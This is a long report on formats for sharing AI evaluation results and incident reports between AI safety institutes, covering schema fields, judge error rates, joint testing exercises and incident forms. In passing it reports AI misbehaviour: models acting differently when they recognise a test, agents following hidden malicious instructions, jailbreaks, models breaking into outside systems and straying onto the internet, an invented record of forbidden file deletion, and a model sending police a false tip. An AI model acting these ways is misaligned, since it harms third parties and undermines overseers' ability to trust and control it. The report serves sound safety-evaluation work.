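The format accepts incomplete records, so a contributor who doesn't know which harness produced a score can enter "unknown". Batzner and colleagues included a field only if someone already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others could be expected to report it in future. These choices make old results easy to include, but they favour facts that people already publish.

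The result is a lot of gaps. These are the average shares of records with each field filled in, across the collection's 31 source formats:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Company that served the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

When every result, rather than every format, counts equally, the serving company is missing or "unknown" for more than 98% of results. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a source of results from research papers, so these figures are a poor guide to what institutes have in their own logs. A format that made such details compulsory would have excluded most of the collection. Institutes can include these details in new records, so a national profile could require temperature and the serving company.

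Each run gets its own random identifier rather than a fingerprint calculated from the model, test and settings. Treating two runs with the same fingerprint as the same evaluation works only if someone can list every setting that matters. In the Entity-Matching case, a fingerprint based on HELM's recipe would have been the same for two sets of questions with nothing in common.

With random identifiers, conflicting runs all remain visible, and the analyst has to decide which are duplicates. That can be difficult because, according to EvalEval's comments, a run's human-readable label includes the time the record was created, so a result that two people submit gets two labels. Averages over a group of tests also look just like results from one test, so one user's software has to guess which is which. The list of comments had 79 open and none resolved.

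### What conversion loses

Few testers will fill in these records by hand, so most will rely on the converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-eval, which can introduce errors. If an lm-eval log has no numeric score for a question, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as wrong. Suppose a model gets 72 of 90 questions right and the scoring software crashes on another 10. The model's accuracy on the scored questions is 80%, but someone who recalculates it from the converted file will get 72%.

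The Inspect converter keeps a lot: the scores and their standard errors, the available tools, the limits on each run, the number of tokens used and, if the log includes them, the judge model and its instructions. Batzner and colleagues don't list what it leaves out, but a comparison of the two formats suggests several losses:

- **Separate attempts.** Inspect can ask each question several times and combine the scores. The converter uses the combined score when there is one, so one success in five attempts can become five records with a score of 0.2.
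- **The judge's reasons.** An Inspect log can contain the judge's explanation of each score. The common format has no field for it.
- **The system prompt.** For single questions, the converter takes the input from the user's messages only. A system prompt may survive in the run's general settings, or not at all.
- **The order of events.** Inspect logs each call to the model and each change to an agent's stored data. The common format keeps the messages and tool calls.

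An institute that investigates a surprising result will want all of these, so the sender should keep the original log and put its hash in the common record.

### What safety tests need in addition

People mostly use a maths score to compare models. A safety test usually supports a decision, and the same score can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay from the Canadian government, advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents. A record could go further and state the claim itself:

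| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do X | One genuine success, with a check that the model didn't cheat |
| The model can't do X | A serious attempt to get its best performance, with safeguards off |
| Users can rarely get it to do X | The public version with safeguards on, and testers who try hard to get past them |
| The model helps people do X | People who attempt X with the model and others who attempt it without |

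Tests of the last kind are called uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, the American institute published draft guidance on them for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. *Every Eval Ever* has no obvious place to record a control group of people without the model.

**Elicitation effort.** Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. Testers who do too little of it can make a capable model look weak, and those who do too much on the questions used for scoring inflate the score. The Network's July guidance suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap between them. A record should show how many versions the testers tried and how many questions they kept back for the final score.

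The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. Batzner and colleagues' collection includes these scores on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research:

| Model | Claude Code scaffold | CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

An institute that had tested the models only with CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer one was worse. A claim that a model can't do something needs supporting results from more than one scaffold.

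The record should state which safeguards were on and why. The Network also advises testers to document any attempts to bypass them, including the methods used and their effects. A 99% refusal rate is much less informative if nobody tried to get past the refusals.

**Attempts and budget.** A system with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 65% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 10% to a customer who wants one reliable answer. In comments on the American benchmark guidance, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy isn't enough and that reliability should be a separate objective.

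Agents also need a limit on tokens or money, and the record should give the limit and how many runs reached it. But money spent is a poor measure of effort. On the CocoaBench test, two scaffolds scored 45.1% with GPT-5.4, at total costs of $111 and $166. A third cost $342 and scored 36.6%.

**Judge errors.** In many safety tests, a second model decides whether an answer was harmful. Suppose the tested model complies with 2% of dangerous requests. The judge recognises 90% of the harmful answers, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate will be

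0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.7%

This is over three times the true rate, although the judge is right about 95% of the time. A receiver who knows both error rates can correct the figure:

(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The overall 95% isn't enough for this. A small random sample of human checks isn't enough either, because 100 answers would include only about two harmful ones. People should also read extra answers that the judge flagged. ISED also recommends disclosing the judge's version and prompt, since a change in either can alter the error rates.

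**Signs that the model recognised the test.** Models sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test, and they may behave differently when they think so. The Network asks testers to report such remarks, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The most useful numbers are the separate failure rates for runs with and without a remark. If a model breaks the rules in 12 of 150 runs without a remark and in 0 of 50 runs with one, the overall rate of 6% probably understates how often it would break them outside a test.

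### The standard error of a pass rate

A pass rate from a limited number of questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on similar ones. If a model passes a share p of n independent questions, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 83 passes out of 100, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76% to 90%. ISED uses the same example but gives 74% to 89%. That matches the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. Two institutes can therefore publish different intervals from identical data. If the record contains the 83 and the 100, the reader can calculate either interval.

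The simple formula works badly for rare events. With no failures in 50 runs, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. As a rough rule, after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 6% here.

Another mistake is to count repeated attempts as separate questions. If testers ask 100 questions five times each, the formula applied to all 500 answers gives 1.7 points instead of 3.8. But if the model always gets the same questions right, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new ones, and 3.8 is still the correct figure. The record therefore needs separate fields for the number of questions and the number of attempts. NIST recommends statistical models that handle this more precisely, and demonstrated them on 22 advanced AI models and three tests.

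Instance-level data also makes comparisons between models more precise. Suppose a second model passes 87 of the same 100 questions. If the reader has only the totals, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 5 points. But if the file shows that both models passed 80 questions, only the first passed 3, and only the second passed 7, the standard error falls to 3.1 points, because both models faced the same questions and most of the variation due to the choice of questions cancels out. The difference still isn't convincing evidence that the second model is better, but an institute would need far fewer additional questions to find out than it would with only the totals.

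### Other formats and guidance

*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, combines run data from *Every Eval Ever* with descriptions of the tests and models. It places each score on a path with up to five levels: a family of tests, a collection, a test, a part of the test and a metric. For example, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. This would keep readers from mistaking an average across tests for a score on a single test.

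The cards also flag missing settings, incomplete documentation, scores from only one source and scores that may not be comparable. These flags are useful, but they don't supply the missing information. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat it, and developers had filled in none.

Each OpenEval entry has a question, every model's response to it and the scores, along with any judge model and its checklist. This makes it better than an overall score for studying judges. But the published example identifies the judge only by the alias "gpt-4o", and the system prompt is an empty string, which could mean that there was none or that nobody recorded it.

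Eval Factsheets, which Bordes and colleagues proposed in 2025, documents how a test works and leaves out the data from individual runs. An institute could write one factsheet per test and link every result to it.

The American institute's guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is a prose document. It covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026. The Network based its own document on this guidance.

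| Format | What a receiving institute gets | What it would still have to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Scores with their meaning and known settings | Elicitation effort, judge errors, the claim |
| Evaluation Cards | The same, plus context and warnings about gaps | Whatever the original source left out |
| OpenEval | Questions, answers and how a judge scored them | Judge errors, the claim |
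| Eval Factsheets | A description of the test | The results |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Advice on good practice | A file that software can read |

*Every Eval Ever* is probably the best starting point for institutes because it already has converters and can hold extra details. But institutes would need to agree on names and definitions for the additional safety test fields.

### An annotated record

Here is how Country A's institute might record run 204, in which model X deleted files without permission. The values are invented, and a real file would omit the explanatory notes after the slashes because JSON doesn't allow comments.

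```
{
  "evaluation": "country-a/run-204",
  "model": "developer-a/model-x/3",
  "deployment": { ... },             // host, safeguards, tools
  "evaluator": "third_party",        // not the developer
  "claim": "With a command line, the model sometimes
            deletes files without permission",
  "elicitation": { "prompts_tried": 3, "tuning_tasks": 20 },
  "limits": {
    "attempts_per_task": 1,
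    "tokens_per_run": 500000,
    "runs_that_hit_limit": 12
  },
  "result": {
    "metric": "share of runs with a forbidden deletion",
    "lower_is_better": true,
    "failures": 4,
    "runs": 200,                     // 200 different tasks
    "interval_95": [0.008, 0.050],
    "interval_method": "wilson"
  },
  "judge": {
    "model": "developer-b/model-j/2",
    "flagged": 4,
    "confirmed": 4,                  // people read all four
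    "unflagged_read": 56,            // random sample of 196
    "missed": 0
  },
  "test_recognition": {
    "runs_with_remark": 30,
    "failures_among_them": 0
  },
  "log": { "file": "run-204.eval", "sha256": "5d1f..." }
}
```

The four confirmed deletions are enough to support the claim that deletions "sometimes" happen, but they are much weaker evidence for a rate of 2%. The interval of 0.8% to 5% depends on the judge having missed no deletions. If the 140 transcripts that nobody read contained eight more, a random sample of 56 would still have missed all of them about 6% of the time, so a true total of 12 in 200 can't be ruled out.

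The model deleted nothing in the 30 runs in which it mentioned a test. That doesn't show that it behaved better when it suspected one, because at a deletion rate of 2%, 30 runs would have no deletions more than half the time. In another 12 runs, the model ran out of tokens before finishing and might have deleted something if it had continued. Country B's institute can ask for the logs to see how far it got.

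## What joint tests between institutes show

Members of the Network have tested the same models together three times. They were more interested in comparing methods than in ranking models, so they also published many of the mistakes and disagreements. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) links the exercises to meetings in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver.

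| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models in the main tests |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Tasks for agents with tools |
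| Languages | English, and fourteen in one test | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |

Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part in the second and third exercises, mostly by translating prompts and checking answers. The reports on those two exercises don't list the United States as a participant. AISI's July 2026 account of the Network's work doesn't mention a fourth exercise.

### Three scores on one maths test

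In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems, a test called GSM8K. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They also gave it SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these scores:

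| Institute | Maths | Reading | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had used the same eight examples. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final number from the text in different ways, and they had set different token limits for answers. If the institutes had recorded the token limit and the exact version of the scoring code with their results, a reader could have suspected both causes.

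The Network also doesn't define its ± signs. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which gives the British score a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ± is probably one standard error. Readers who took it for a 95% interval would think the British and American results clearly conflict. The 95% intervals are about 93.6 to 96.0 for the British result and 95.4 to 97.4 for the American one, so they overlap slightly. The difference between the scores could be due to chance or to the British team's use of different worked examples. A record needs a label for the type of interval and a hash of the worked examples.

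Scores on the reading test differed by more than 9 points because the American team deliberately spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two teams kept theirs simple. None of the three scores is wrong, but a reader needs to know how much work each team put into its prompts. The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores from several prompts, so the record should allow a list of scores.

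### Ten languages and one judge

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in every language on Moonshot, its own harness, and native speakers checked an automated judge's verdicts.

The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), names the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) and says that both have 20 to 30 billion weights. But the open versions of Mistral Large at the time had 123 billion, so either the name or the size is wrong. A hash of the weights would have shown which model the institutes tested.

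On average, people rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, it disagreed on 5% or less.

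Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a poor judge. The Japanese team published the full counts for one set of prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |

The judge agreed with people on the acceptability of 90% of Model 1's answers and 95% of Model 2's, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. A record with only the agreement rate would make this judge look good, so the record needs all the counts in the table.

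A shared format should also record who the human labellers were. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, cites the gaps in Japanese and Telugu as differences from "human expert assessment". One person labelled the Telugu answers, and the Canadian team that ran this part warned that the labels could be biased. The people who labelled the Japanese answers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made the two agree more often.

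Other differences would be invisible in a record that said only "Cantonese, acceptable":

- **The language of the answer.** One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. A good score may therefore say little about its safeguards in Cantonese.
- **The law that applied.** One prompt concerned copying T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The labellers judged it from Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so copying the poem wasn't a misuse at all.
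- **The reason an answer was harmless.** Some Telugu answers were gibberish. They counted as acceptable because they contained nothing dangerous, and a more fluent model might do worse.

### Three ways to fail

The third exercise tested agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, each agent had simulated tools and 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but came with malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, and some were harmless but easy to handle carelessly.

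*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. Results were slightly better in English overall, though not for every model or type of task. In one case, both agents refused in English to impersonate a phone company and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN, but complied when asked in Telugu. The Korean team compared 239 pairs of English and Korean results and found 50 that passed only in English and 9 that passed only in Korean.

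An agent could fail by doing harm, refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly, and a single pass rate doesn't show which kind of failure occurred or how failures differed between languages. On the data-leak tasks, Model A had technical failures in about 14% of cases in Telugu and 1.3% in English. The Canadian team found that agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but couldn't finish it, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

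It can also hide how the testers counted. Different chapters of the report give Model A's English pass rate as 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%. The first figure is 89 passes out of 156. If somebody left out seven tasks that people couldn't judge, the same 89 passes would give 59.7%. Different labels could also explain the gap. A record could prevent the confusion by giving counts, as in this example, where every number except the first two is invented:

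```json
{
  "tasks": 156,
  "passed": 89,
  "could_not_judge": 7,
  "failed": {
    "did_harm": 41,
    "refused_harmless_task": 4,
    "technical_failure": 15
  }
}
```

Two automated judges, Models C and D, disagreed with people an average of about 23% and 28% of the time when judging agents, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. This was worse than the earlier judge had done on conversations, though the tests weren't directly comparable. When the judges disagreed with people, they were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges marked it as a pass.

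Judges need proper identifiers as much as the models they assess do. The Farsi chapter reports that Model C, acting as a judge, disagreed with people on only 4% of tasks with hidden malicious instructions. The Japanese chapter reports that on data-leak tasks of this kind in Japanese, Model C gave Model A a pass on 28%, while people gave it a pass on 76%. But the Japanese chapter also warns that its model letters may not match those in the rest of the report, so a reader can't tell whether one judge behaved very differently in the two languages or the chapters describe two judges.

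### Temperature, attempts and token limits

The hacking tests used 79 puzzles from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In each puzzle, an agent searches for a hidden piece of text. Models E and F had ten attempts at each puzzle, with the same tools, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of puzzles affected the results most. In a baseline run at a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles and 11% of the Cybench puzzles. Changing the prompt or removing single tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis.

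When temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's results hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings caused the difference. Model F could choose each word only from the 64 most likely ones (top_k), and only from the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability (top_p). Model E had neither restriction, so at the same temperature it could choose much less likely words. A record that gives temperature is therefore incomplete without top_k and top_p.

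The report's summary swaps the two models' results, stating that Model F declined and Model E was largely unaffected. UK AISI repeats the error. Anyone who read only the summary would tune the wrong model. A file produced directly from the logs would have kept each score with its model.

The number of attempts mattered because agents were inconsistent. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, two single attempts will give different results half the time. Two institutes that each tried every puzzle once could therefore expect to disagree on as many as 22 puzzles for Model F, even with identical set-ups. Uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts. The record should keep the result of each attempt so that readers can tell an unreliable agent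 from an incapable one.

Agents that ran out of tokens did not always need more. Model E ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling its limit to 5 million tokens barely helped because the agent mostly repeated itself. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failures and often gave up long before. A record needs to state why each attempt ended, because "failed" covers both running out of tokens and giving up.

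Some failures were the testers' fault. In one puzzle, they told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Agents could still solve most of these puzzles another way, so deleting them could also distort the score. The record should flag the affected attempts and let readers decide whether to count them.

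### What a log can settle and what needs a rerun

Documenting a result means recording what the testers did and what came out, while reproducing it means running the test again and getting a similar result. Good documentation can often show why two scores differ, but not always how large the effect was.

Two problems affected Singapore's maths score. The scoring program failed to find the number in some complete answers, which anyone with the saved text can score again. The token limit cut off other answers, and only a new run can show whether the model would have got them right. The Network doesn't say how many of the 6.3 points came from each problem.

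| Question about a score | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the program misread the answers? | The saved answers |
| Was the judge too lenient? | People who read the saved answers |
| Would a lower token limit have reduced the score? | Logs with token counts |
| Would a higher limit have raised it? | A rerun |
| Did a bad translation change the score? | The prompts reveal the error, a rerun its effect |
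| Did the computers that served the model matter? | A rerun on other computers |

In the third exercise, the institutes used logs of finished attempts to count how many tokens each had used and calculate how many would have succeeded under limits as low as 10,000. They couldn't do the same for higher limits, so they had to run the test again with a limit of 5 million.

A log may not be enough to resolve a translation problem. In the second exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy". Anyone who speaks both languages can spot the error in the log, but they would need a new run to find out whether the model would have refused a better translation.

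Japan and Australia reran the second exercise's tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but a slightly different environment. Vij and colleagues don't show the Japanese and Australian scores alongside Singapore's. They say that three trial runs in English and two in Japanese were "sufficiently consistent", but don't give the differences. An institute that later got a score four points lower couldn't tell whether the difference was normal. The record should therefore list the score from each repeated run separately.

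Outsiders can't rerun the third exercise because the report withholds the models' names. At least three of the four main models had open weights, so anyone with enough computing power could have checked the results if the report had named the models.

### Old models and helpful colleagues

These exercises are better evidence of how testing goes wrong than of how often it does. They covered few models, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable agents might make better use of a higher token limit. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 57% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

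The three joint exercises made few direct comparisons between institutes. Only the first published several institutes' scores for the same model on the same test. In the other two, the institutes mostly divided the work, which kept the set-ups consistent but gave them fewer chances to reach different results.

The partners were also unusually helpful to each other. In the first exercise, technical staff met every week and resolved the maths discrepancy by sharing code. Someone who found only the figure "89.9" in a database several years later would probably have accepted it. Institutes that don't coordinate in advance are likely to differ more than these did and to notice fewer of the differences.

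### What the members agreed in February 2026

The Network turned some of these lessons into principles, which AISI published after the San Diego meeting. Seven of the eight have fairly direct consequences for a data format:

| Agreed principle | What a record would need |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before testing | The purpose and the claim |
| Make methods transparent and, in principle, repeatable | Settings, code version and logs |
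| Fit the test to best-case or everyday performance | Which of the two the testers wanted |
| Check the quality of results | Who read the transcripts, and how many |
| Report each evaluation separately | One record per evaluation |
| Make results robust and applicable to real use | Uncertainty and a description of the set-up |
| Consider different languages and cultures | The language of prompts and answers |

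The eighth principle is that non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings. A format can include a field for a summary, but somebody still has to write a clear one, and the mix-up between Models E and F shows that they should check it against the data.

Two of the five open questions are mainly about choosing tests: what to prioritise, and whether to start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing a test measures could lead to harm. A third question, what to share, affects which fields an institute can send abroad. A fourth, how to test whole AI systems and not only models, will determine how much detail a record must include about tools, safeguards and other software.

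A report template with a small shared core and national profiles would leave members some freedom, but the joint tests don't clearly show which fields belong in the core. Differences in prompting accompanied a gap of more than 9 points on the reading test, yet new prompts had no significant effect on the hacking agents. Members therefore can't safely drop a field just because it made no difference in an earlier test.

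## What an incident report must contain

Testers can decide what to record before an evaluation starts, but incidents are unplanned. The first person to report one may be a victim, a journalist or an employee of the company responsible, each of whom knows only part of what happened. Public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on journalists.

### How existing collections store an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, separates reports from incidents. A report is usually a press article, and an incident is the event it describes. Editors attach the reports they find to the incident.

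In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. AIID's editors made three incidents of this. One of them, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026), looks like this when shortened:

```
Incident ID:    1629
Incident date:  2026-07-30
Report count:   16
Developer:      Anthropic and others
Deployer:       Irregular, Anthropic and others
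Harmed:         unidentified companies
AI systems:     Claude, an internal research model and others
```

The AI Incident Database dates the intrusion to 30 July, the day of the disclosure, because Anthropic didn't say when it happened. The editors explain this in a note. The intrusion can't have happened that day, because Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The database's *Incident 998*, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as the killer of his own sons, is dated 15 August 2024, which stands for "sometime in August". A program that reads only the date field will treat both dates as exact.

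Editors can also classify incidents with several taxonomies. One has 70 criteria about the harm and the people involved, and another has 18 about the system's goal, its methods and the technical cause of the failure. Software applies a third taxonomy, from MIT, and classified the AI Incident Database's record of a court document with invented quotations under "false or misleading information". The record for Incident 1629 lists no taxonomy, so a search by category would not return it.

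AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar collection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes both collections as taking submissions from the public, filtering them and publishing the result. AIAAIC's name suggests that its scope is wider than AIID's and could include a controversy about an ordinary algorithm even if nobody was harmed.

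The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then summarizes each event and gives a reason for classifying it as an incident or a hazard.

### Why nobody can add the counts together

Anthropic's three intrusions appear in two of these collections:

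| Source | Entries | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own account | 3 intrusions | The earliest in April |
| AIID | 3 | 30 July for each |
| OECD monitor | 2 | 30 July and 1 September |

The monitor has two entries, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and each covers all three intrusions. Both list harm to reputation, but the first also lists harm to human or fundamental rights, and the second also lists harm to property. Anyone who added the two collections together would count five incidents.

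The usual way to combine overlapping lists is

total = A + B − overlap

Here A is 3 and B is 2, but the overlap can't be counted because each OECD entry matches all three AIID entries. The formula works only if entries in both collections represent the same kind of thing.

What the AI Incident Database (AIID) counts as one incident also varies. Its page *Claude*, which lists incidents involving that model, has a single entry for the Anthropic and OpenAI agents that strayed onto the live internet during tests by the UK institute. Another entry covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned.

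Where editors look also affects which incidents a collection includes. Atherton (2026), who edits AIID, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 as a measure of how often harm occurs. Atherton noticed fake videos around Kosovo's election and then worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents are about Kosovo, which has under two million people. An analyst who divided incidents by population might conclude that Kosovo had one of the highest rates of AI harm in the world.

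Trends can be hard to follow even within one collection. The method described in the OECD's *Event Registry data* applies only to entries from before November 2024, so a jump after that date could come from a change in method. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, treats the monitor's data as shares of media coverage across 14 themes, which is a sensible use. Institutes can also use the collections to find events they missed, but they shouldn't use them to calculate how often AI fails.

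### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD built its common reporting framework from four existing sources: the AI Incident Database, its own AI incidents monitor, its classification of AI systems and its portal for product recalls. Of the 88 candidate criteria these provided, the OECD kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 to cover details those 10 left out.

Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The following report has all seven, with invented values:

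```json
{
  "title": "Chatbot gave bad advice",
  "description": "A chatbot gave a user harmful advice.",
  "relation_of_ai": ["direct cause"],
  "submitter": "researcher, partial knowledge of the incident",
  "supporting_material": "(link to a news article)",
  "severity": ["incident"],
  "harm_type": ["psychological"]
}
```

A receiving institute can't tell from this which chatbot gave the advice, or where or when. The date, the country, and the system's name and version are all optional, even though the country is one of the 10 criteria that most of the older schemes already had. The name and version share one free-text field, as in ETSI's schema, so a computer couldn't match "Claude" with "Haiku 4.5" or a full API name.

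The OECD wanted a short list of mandatory criteria to make reporting easier. This approach has some merit, because a person harmed by a chatbot often doesn't know its version, and a mandatory version field would encourage guesses. But a national profile could make the field mandatory and accept "unknown" as an answer.

Other parts of the framework are better. Submitters identify themselves from a list that separates the developer's staff from users, affected people and government bodies, which gives the reader some idea of whether the submitter might have an interest in how the incident is described. A four-step scale describes the system's autonomy, from only supporting a person to acting with no human in the loop. A separate checkbox covers incidents that several AI systems caused together.

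### The EU's two forms and CSET's list

In September 2025, the European Commission published a draft form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*. On the page announcing the form, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission invited comments until 7 November and gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. The form is labelled version 1.0.0, but it is a draft, and both its fields and the August 2026 start date could change.

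Many of the form's fields suit physical products, such as those for catalogue number, serial number, lot number and firmware version. If a factory made a bad batch of sensors for surgical robots, the manufacturer could use the lot number to identify which robots to recall. But a model that millions of people use through the same servers has no lot number, and the form has no field for the date of an API snapshot or the company that served the model.

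One field is labelled only "Model". It is next to the catalogue number, so it probably means the product model, as with a car. Someone reporting a failure of an AI system could easily enter the name of the AI model inside it instead, and either answer would look correct.

The Commission issued a separate template on 4 November 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) says that its fields follow the incident-reporting commitment in the EU's code of practice. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) says that the template came as PDF and Word files. A foreign institute that received a completed template would therefore have to extract the facts from a document.

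The same event can be reported on both EU forms. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models report to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities too, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. If a hospital system built on such a model fails, the system's provider and the model's developer may both have to file. The high-risk form has a section for reports already made under other laws, which could link the two reports if it is filled in. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk systems does not cover general-purpose models.

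CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a list of components for compulsory reports in *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025). The paper reviewed existing AI incident databases and reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, and found that none of the AI schemes covered every component. The databases were especially short of technical detail because they draw on press articles, which seldom include it. The paper proposes requiring companies to attach the system card, the model card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) and a datasheet on the training data.

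The proposed list also includes a record of the safeguards that were in place before the incident. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a safeguard failed or was never installed. Regulators would word the questions themselves, so two countries could adopt the list and still produce incompatible forms.

| | OECD framework | EU high-risk draft | CSET list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system | Name and version, optional | Name, software version, serial and lot number, EU registration | System card, model card, datasheet |
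| When | First known occurrence, optional | Incident, detection, awareness that it must be reported, submission | Start and end |
| Where | Country, optional | Only through the authority that receives the report | City, state, country |
| Cause | Six categories | Free text, from the provider | Technical and other factors |
| Earlier safeguards | Free text | Free text | Separate element |
| Number of people | Optional | Estimated users affected | Exposed population |
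| Updates | No field | Initial, follow-up and final reports | No field |

### One false tip in two forms

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which contains a claim to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page had no description of the killer.

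Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it to avoid forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

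Neither form was designed for a test in the United States, but both are meant to describe AI failures, so this is a fair trial of their fields:

| Fact | OECD framework | EU high-risk draft |
|---|---|---|
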